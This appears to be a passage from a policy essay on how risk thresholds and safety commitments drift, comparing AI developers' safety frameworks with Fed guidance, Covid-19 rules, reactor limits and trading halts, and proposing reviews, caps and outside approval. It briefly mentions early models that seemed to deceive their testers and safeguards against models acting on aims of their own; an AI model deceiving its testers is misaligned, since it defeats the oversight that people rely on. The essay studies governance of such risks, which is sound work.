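| Fed drops 6.5 percent unemployment, 2014 | Indicator changed meaning | Its rate-setting committee | No |
| Germany replaces infections with hospital admissions, 2021 | Indicator changed meaning | Cabinet | Yes, parliament |
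| Germany lets shops reopen at higher incidence, March 2021 | Unwanted consequence | Chancellor and state premiers | No |
| Millstone averages its thermometers, 2012 | Unwanted consequence | Plant owner | Yes, NRC |
| Turkey Point runs above 100 °F, July 2014 | Unwanted consequence | Plant owner | Yes, NRC |
| WHO separates its phases from national action, 2013 | Mild event | WHO | No |
| US exchanges raise halt thresholds, 1998 | Mild event | Exchanges | Yes, regulators |
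| Turkey Point's limit rises to 104 °F, August 2014 | Margin larger than needed | Plant owner | Yes, NRC |
| Millstone's limit rises to 80 °F, 2014 | Margin larger than needed | Plant owner | Yes, NRC |
| US exchanges lower halt thresholds, 2012 | Rule missed a crash | Exchanges | Yes, regulators |

Some of these labels are debatable. People rarely ask what a number means until it is about to matter, so it can be hard to tell whether they revised a threshold because the indicator's meaning had changed or because they disliked the consequence. One test is whether the revision spared them something they wanted to avoid. The Fed had little to escape in 2014, since unemployment below 6.5 percent did not oblige it to act, but the German leaders who loosened the rules in March 2021 would otherwise have had to keep shops shut. Another test is whether the stated reason supports the particular new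 rule. Vaccination was a reason to count hospital patients instead of infections, but the spread of a more contagious variant was no reason to reopen shops.

Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment in February 2026 fits two of the causes. The company said its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which is a complaint about the indicator. But the withdrawal also let it escape a burden. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without something like a pause.

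### Have the goalposts for AI already moved?

The best evidence on how AI developers revise their commitments is Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), which traced 710 commitments through every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Of the 306 that changed in substance, 230 (75 percent) became weaker, disappeared or moved to a less binding document.

Zhu also checked whether readers could learn of each change from the developer's own account of the revision. Of the 392 changes (including new commitments) for which an account existed, 118 were not mentioned in it. For another 134, the account named the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. Together these omissions affected 64 percent of the changes, and they were more common for weakened commitments (70 percent) than for strengthened ones (52 percent). For example, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold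 as AI research accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 pace. It later removed the number and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

A weaker commitment is not always a worse one, as the case of Turkey Point's canals shows. The classification also relied heavily on Claude models, and no second person independently checked Zhu's judgements. The models' classifications matched Zhu's fairly well on whether a commitment had become weaker, but less well on whether the developer had announced the change.

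The "retroactive" if-then proposal is meant to undo this kind of drift. Companies would honour the rule that a sensible person might have written in 2020 about deceptive AI, pausing until safety researchers agree on safeguards and the companies have put them in place. Advocates think a system that looks dangerous is reason enough to stop, whether or not it clearly met a condition.

The same method would have worked for American trading halts. The federal working group of 1988 had wanted a threshold of about 12 percent, so 4.5 percent was clearly not what it had intended. The method would have failed in Germany, because an old standard is a good guide only if a given level of the indicator still carries the same danger. The 2020 rule would have imposed restrictions in August 2021 at an incidence of 50, although by then the same number of infections sent far fewer people to hospital.

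For AI, that is in dispute. Someone who imagined a deceptive machine in 2020 probably imagined one that could do a lot of damage, but the first models that seemed to deceive their testers could do little outside the test. This is a fair reply to the retroactive argument, though it weakens as models become more capable.

Another problem with the proposal is that its author chose the 2020 conditions after seeing which ones models had met. Commitments that companies wrote down, such as the one on self-copying models that Anthropic dropped in 2024, avoid this problem and are therefore better evidence of moved goalposts.

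### Say what crossing the threshold obliges

A reactor operator knows before a generator breaks that the plant must shut down if the repair takes longer than the rules allow. AI companies' obligations are often less clear, even to people who follow them closely. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that it rated High in cybersecurity under its own framework. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks such policies, Gallagher argues that this rating should have required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only if the model could also work by itself for long periods, which OpenAI had no robust way to test.

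A numerical threshold doesn't solve this by itself, because a commitment also has to specify which models it covers and what happens to them. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. As Gallagher recounts, a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent, and said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

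When the committed party does the measuring, heavy obligations give it a motive to find that a threshold has not been crossed. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because declaring otherwise would have required a pause, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. Millstone's owner had a similar motive when it wanted to average its thermometer readings, but it had to persuade the NRC.

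Detailed instructions can also be wrong for the event that occurs, as when WHO's plan called for containing an influenza virus that had already crossed the Atlantic. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reports that after a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics argued that fixed design rules did not encourage companies to think about safety as a whole. Several industries turned to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer. But there is little evidence on how well they work, and some engineers think they give false reassurance.

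The reactor rules suggest a compromise, since a fault usually gives the operator a set time to fix it before the reactor must shut down. An AI developer whose model crossed a threshold might first have to notify a regulator and admit outside testers, then install safeguards by a deadline or withdraw the model. The first steps would be small enough that an honest company would have less reason to deny the crossing. This should work for safeguards that a company can build in months. It would not remove the pressure to deny a crossing at higher thresholds, where Karnofsky thinks adequate security could require a pause of years.

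### Limit the drift when only one condition is met

English and Sack wanted a cap on how far the Fed's interest rate could drift from its normal level while only one of the 2020 conditions was met. Some AI policies also require more than one condition to be met. Anthropic commits to a delay only if its own model crosses a threshold and certain things are true of its competitors. OpenAI read its cybersecurity rule as requiring both a capability it had found and one it couldn't reliably measure. If nobody can establish that the second condition holds, the commitment doesn't limit how far models can go past the first.

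A cap would set that limit. For example, a developer might be allowed to train models with up to 4 times the effective compute of the one that crossed the threshold. Beyond that, it would need the safeguards whatever its rivals did. If effective compute grew 9-fold a year, the developer would reach the cap after about seven and a half months. These figures are illustrative, and anyone setting a real cap would need to justify the multiple.

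Romer and Romer point out that the Fed also issued guidance about its bond purchases in December 2020 that required only "substantial further progress" towards its goals instead of full achievement. The Fed began reducing the purchases in November 2021, four months before it raised its interest rate. Because each action had its own condition, the Fed could withdraw some of its support while the stricter condition for raising the rate was still unmet.

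The choice of indicator for the cap matters too. Amarnath and Joshi proposed in 2020 that the Fed keep rates low until both wage growth and employment had reached their thresholds. They recognised that prices might rise first, so they included an escape clause that would apply if the public's long-term inflation expectations became unanchored. In 2021, those expectations moved much less than prices did, so the clause might not have released the Fed from its commitment even with inflation above 5 percent.

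Employ America's *In Defense of the 2020 Fed Framework's Emphasis on Full Employment* argues that the drift did not do much harm, because raising rates two or three meetings earlier would probably have changed inflation little and the Fed made up for the delay by moving faster in 2022 and 2023. Even if that is right, AI developers can't always make up for a delay, because they can't recall model weights that thieves have already copied.

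Competition is a bigger problem for this proposal. The cap would bind exactly when rivals had not adopted the safeguards, so for a single company it would amount to the unilateral pause that Anthropic withdrew. The cap makes more sense in a law that covers every developer.

### Check that the indicator still tracks the danger

The thresholds for American trading halts stopped drifting only when the exchanges began to recalculate them on a schedule. Germany and Austin also had to revise their Covid-19 indicators or thresholds as conditions changed.

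AI thresholds need at least as much checking as those in other fields, because what they measure is further from the harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that AI developers use capabilities as a stand-in for risk, whereas older industries estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the contrasting example of a chemical spill, which leads to illness fairly directly. A model that can explain how to make a weapon leads to harm only if someone asks it, succeeds and is not caught.

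The baseline can shift as well. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that many developers assess marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to a baseline, and that they choose different baselines. A similar principle in European transport regulation requires new systems to be at least as safe as existing ones. This works well on railways, where existing systems are safe. If the baseline for AI is what competitors' models can do, each company can release a model slightly more dangerous than the last one and count the added risk as small. Unlike the 250-point threshold, which became too strict as the Dow rose, this threshold would become too loose as capabilities rise.

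Others have also called for scheduled reviews. LawAI, a legal research organisation, told a California working group that updating is "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy", since a law might otherwise soon cover the wrong systems. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, reports criticism that companies' policies lack a clear mechanism for regular updates. He would replace the policies' loosely worded thresholds with a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the simpler abilities that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Testers might be able to measure these earlier and more reliably.

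One objection to reviews is that each one is a chance to loosen the rule. Most of the risk-based changes that reactor owners requested relaxed a deadline or a test, and Zhu's figures show a similar tendency. Another is that reviewers have little data to check an AI threshold against. German officials could see each month what share of infected people needed a hospital bed, but nobody has a series of AI catastrophes from which to calculate how often a given capability leads to one.

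A review could still check the earlier steps between test results and harm, such as whether models that pass the written biology tests also help novices in a laboratory. Anthropic's trial of this was inconclusive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out that a threshold had been crossed. A review would matter most in these cases, when the company also has the strongest reason to want a particular answer.

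### Let someone else approve the changes

In industries that can kill many people, governments usually decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies have to prove that they meet the standard. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which Behrens and Özcan wrote for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, describes this pattern in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. It reports that American reactor operators must show that the chance of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 a year, while the French limit is 1 in 100,000. AI developers set their own thresholds and judge their own models, which Behrens and Özcan call an inversion of normal practice.

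Gallagher prefers the example of accounting. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private nonprofit supervised by the SEC, writes the rules that auditors apply to American companies. An equivalent for AI could employ people with the technical knowledge that most legislatures lack. Gallagher argues that audits alone would not be enough, because a company can easily pass an audit against a weak standard that it wrote itself.

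The record elsewhere is more mixed than either comparison suggests. The NRC and the SEC approved every change in the table that came to them, and most of those changes loosened a limit. The sample is biased, since it includes few requests that failed. But outside approval may be useful more for what applicants have to show than for the requests it blocks. At Turkey Point, the review raised a question about pump seals that had also applied under the old limit.

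Approval also takes time. American exchanges kept an outdated trading halt partly because changing it required the agreement of several exchanges and two regulators. The Fed, by contrast, dropped its unemployment threshold two weeks after agreeing that it was becoming outdated, and few economists would want such decisions to require approval from Congress.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that mature AI risk management could take decades, and that companies should meanwhile publish imperfect commitments and revise them often, as they do with their products. Legislators find it much harder to revise laws often, because every change reopens the political fight. His argument supports frequent revision, but it isn't a reason to make the company the only judge of each change.

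An outside body might also share the developers' incentives. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that governments settled how much risk society would accept from nuclear energy but have not done so for AI, and so have let arms-race logic lower the standard. If officials believe their country must win the race, asking for their consent may not protect anyone.

So far, lawmakers have required developers to explain changes to their frameworks. Zhu describes the two main rules. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must send the AI Office each update, with a changelog, within five business days. Neither rule lets a regulator veto a change. Zhu would also require developers to list every material change and its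 direction. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 of its policy to 3.1, it published a copy with every edit marked, which showed all five material changes, but its written summaries left out two. For the much larger revision that dropped the pause, it published no marked copy, and its account fully identified only 28 of 86 changes.

Such a list costs little and requires no expert regulator, so it is the easiest part of this proposal to defend. The public could learn from it that a company had weakened a commitment, but it would not stop the company from doing so. Anthropic went a little further in April 2026, when it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of its Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, although these powers do not cover the wording of the policy. Williams and Freund wanted more, such as requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain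 capability.

### How far does the comparison hold?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Most concern weapons, treaties or the early nuclear age, while a smaller group covers domestic safety rules, the topic closest to reactor limits. Researchers in this smaller group mostly recommend an expert regulator and levels of acceptable risk set in advance. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is software, changes quickly and comes mainly from private companies, and that people disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that such differences can make the comparison useful, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson.

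Reactor limits rest on well-tested physics, but capability tests are only a few years old, and experts dispute what a high score means. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that it is unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. An outside body can add less when it has no settled method for checking the applicant's calculations, so AI regulators could not simply copy the NRC. They might begin by checking that companies ran the tests they had promised.

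Trading halts are poor precedents for a different reason. A mistaken halt stops trading for fifteen minutes, so exchanges can set the threshold fairly low and trigger halts automatically. A mistaken pause in AI training might last months and let a competitor take the lead, and the harm from a missed warning may be even harder to undo. An automatic trigger is therefore easier to justify for AI if the action is small and temporary, such as a short delay before release.

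A lesson about keeping one's word may not carry over from central banks to a single AI company, and the strongest reason for doubt is that the company has competitors. When the Fed held its rate near zero, no competitor could offer Americans a different policy rate in dollars. Karnofsky says that some companies close behind the leading AI companies would see a pause by one of the leaders as an opportunity.

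Other industries face competition too, however. A stock exchange that halted trading alone would risk losing business to those that stayed open. American exchanges solved this with one market-wide rule under the SEC's supervision. Power companies also compete, but the NRC regulates all American reactors. These cases support common rules for competing firms more than they support voluntary promises. Common rules would be harder to apply to AI developers, though, because nobody has authority over them in every country as the SEC has over every American exchange.

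Defenders of AI thresholds can reply that governments also wrote their Covid-19 rules without a track record to draw on. German politicians agreed on an incidence of 50 within months of the first cases, and researchers in Austin calculated thresholds from about a month of local hospital data. The numbers were often wrong, but people could correct them as they learned. If they had waited until the science was settled, they would have had no plan for the second wave.

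This is a good reply to anyone who wants to postpone thresholds until the tests improve. But the Covid-19 rules got better because daily counts of infections and patients provided quick evidence, and because epidemiologists already understood how diseases spread. AI developers have daily data on what their models do but almost none on the disasters they want to prevent. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a way to collect some, based on the incident rules for nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research. If companies had to report serious incidents and near misses, officials could compare the reports with the capability thresholds and see which warnings had come before real incidents.
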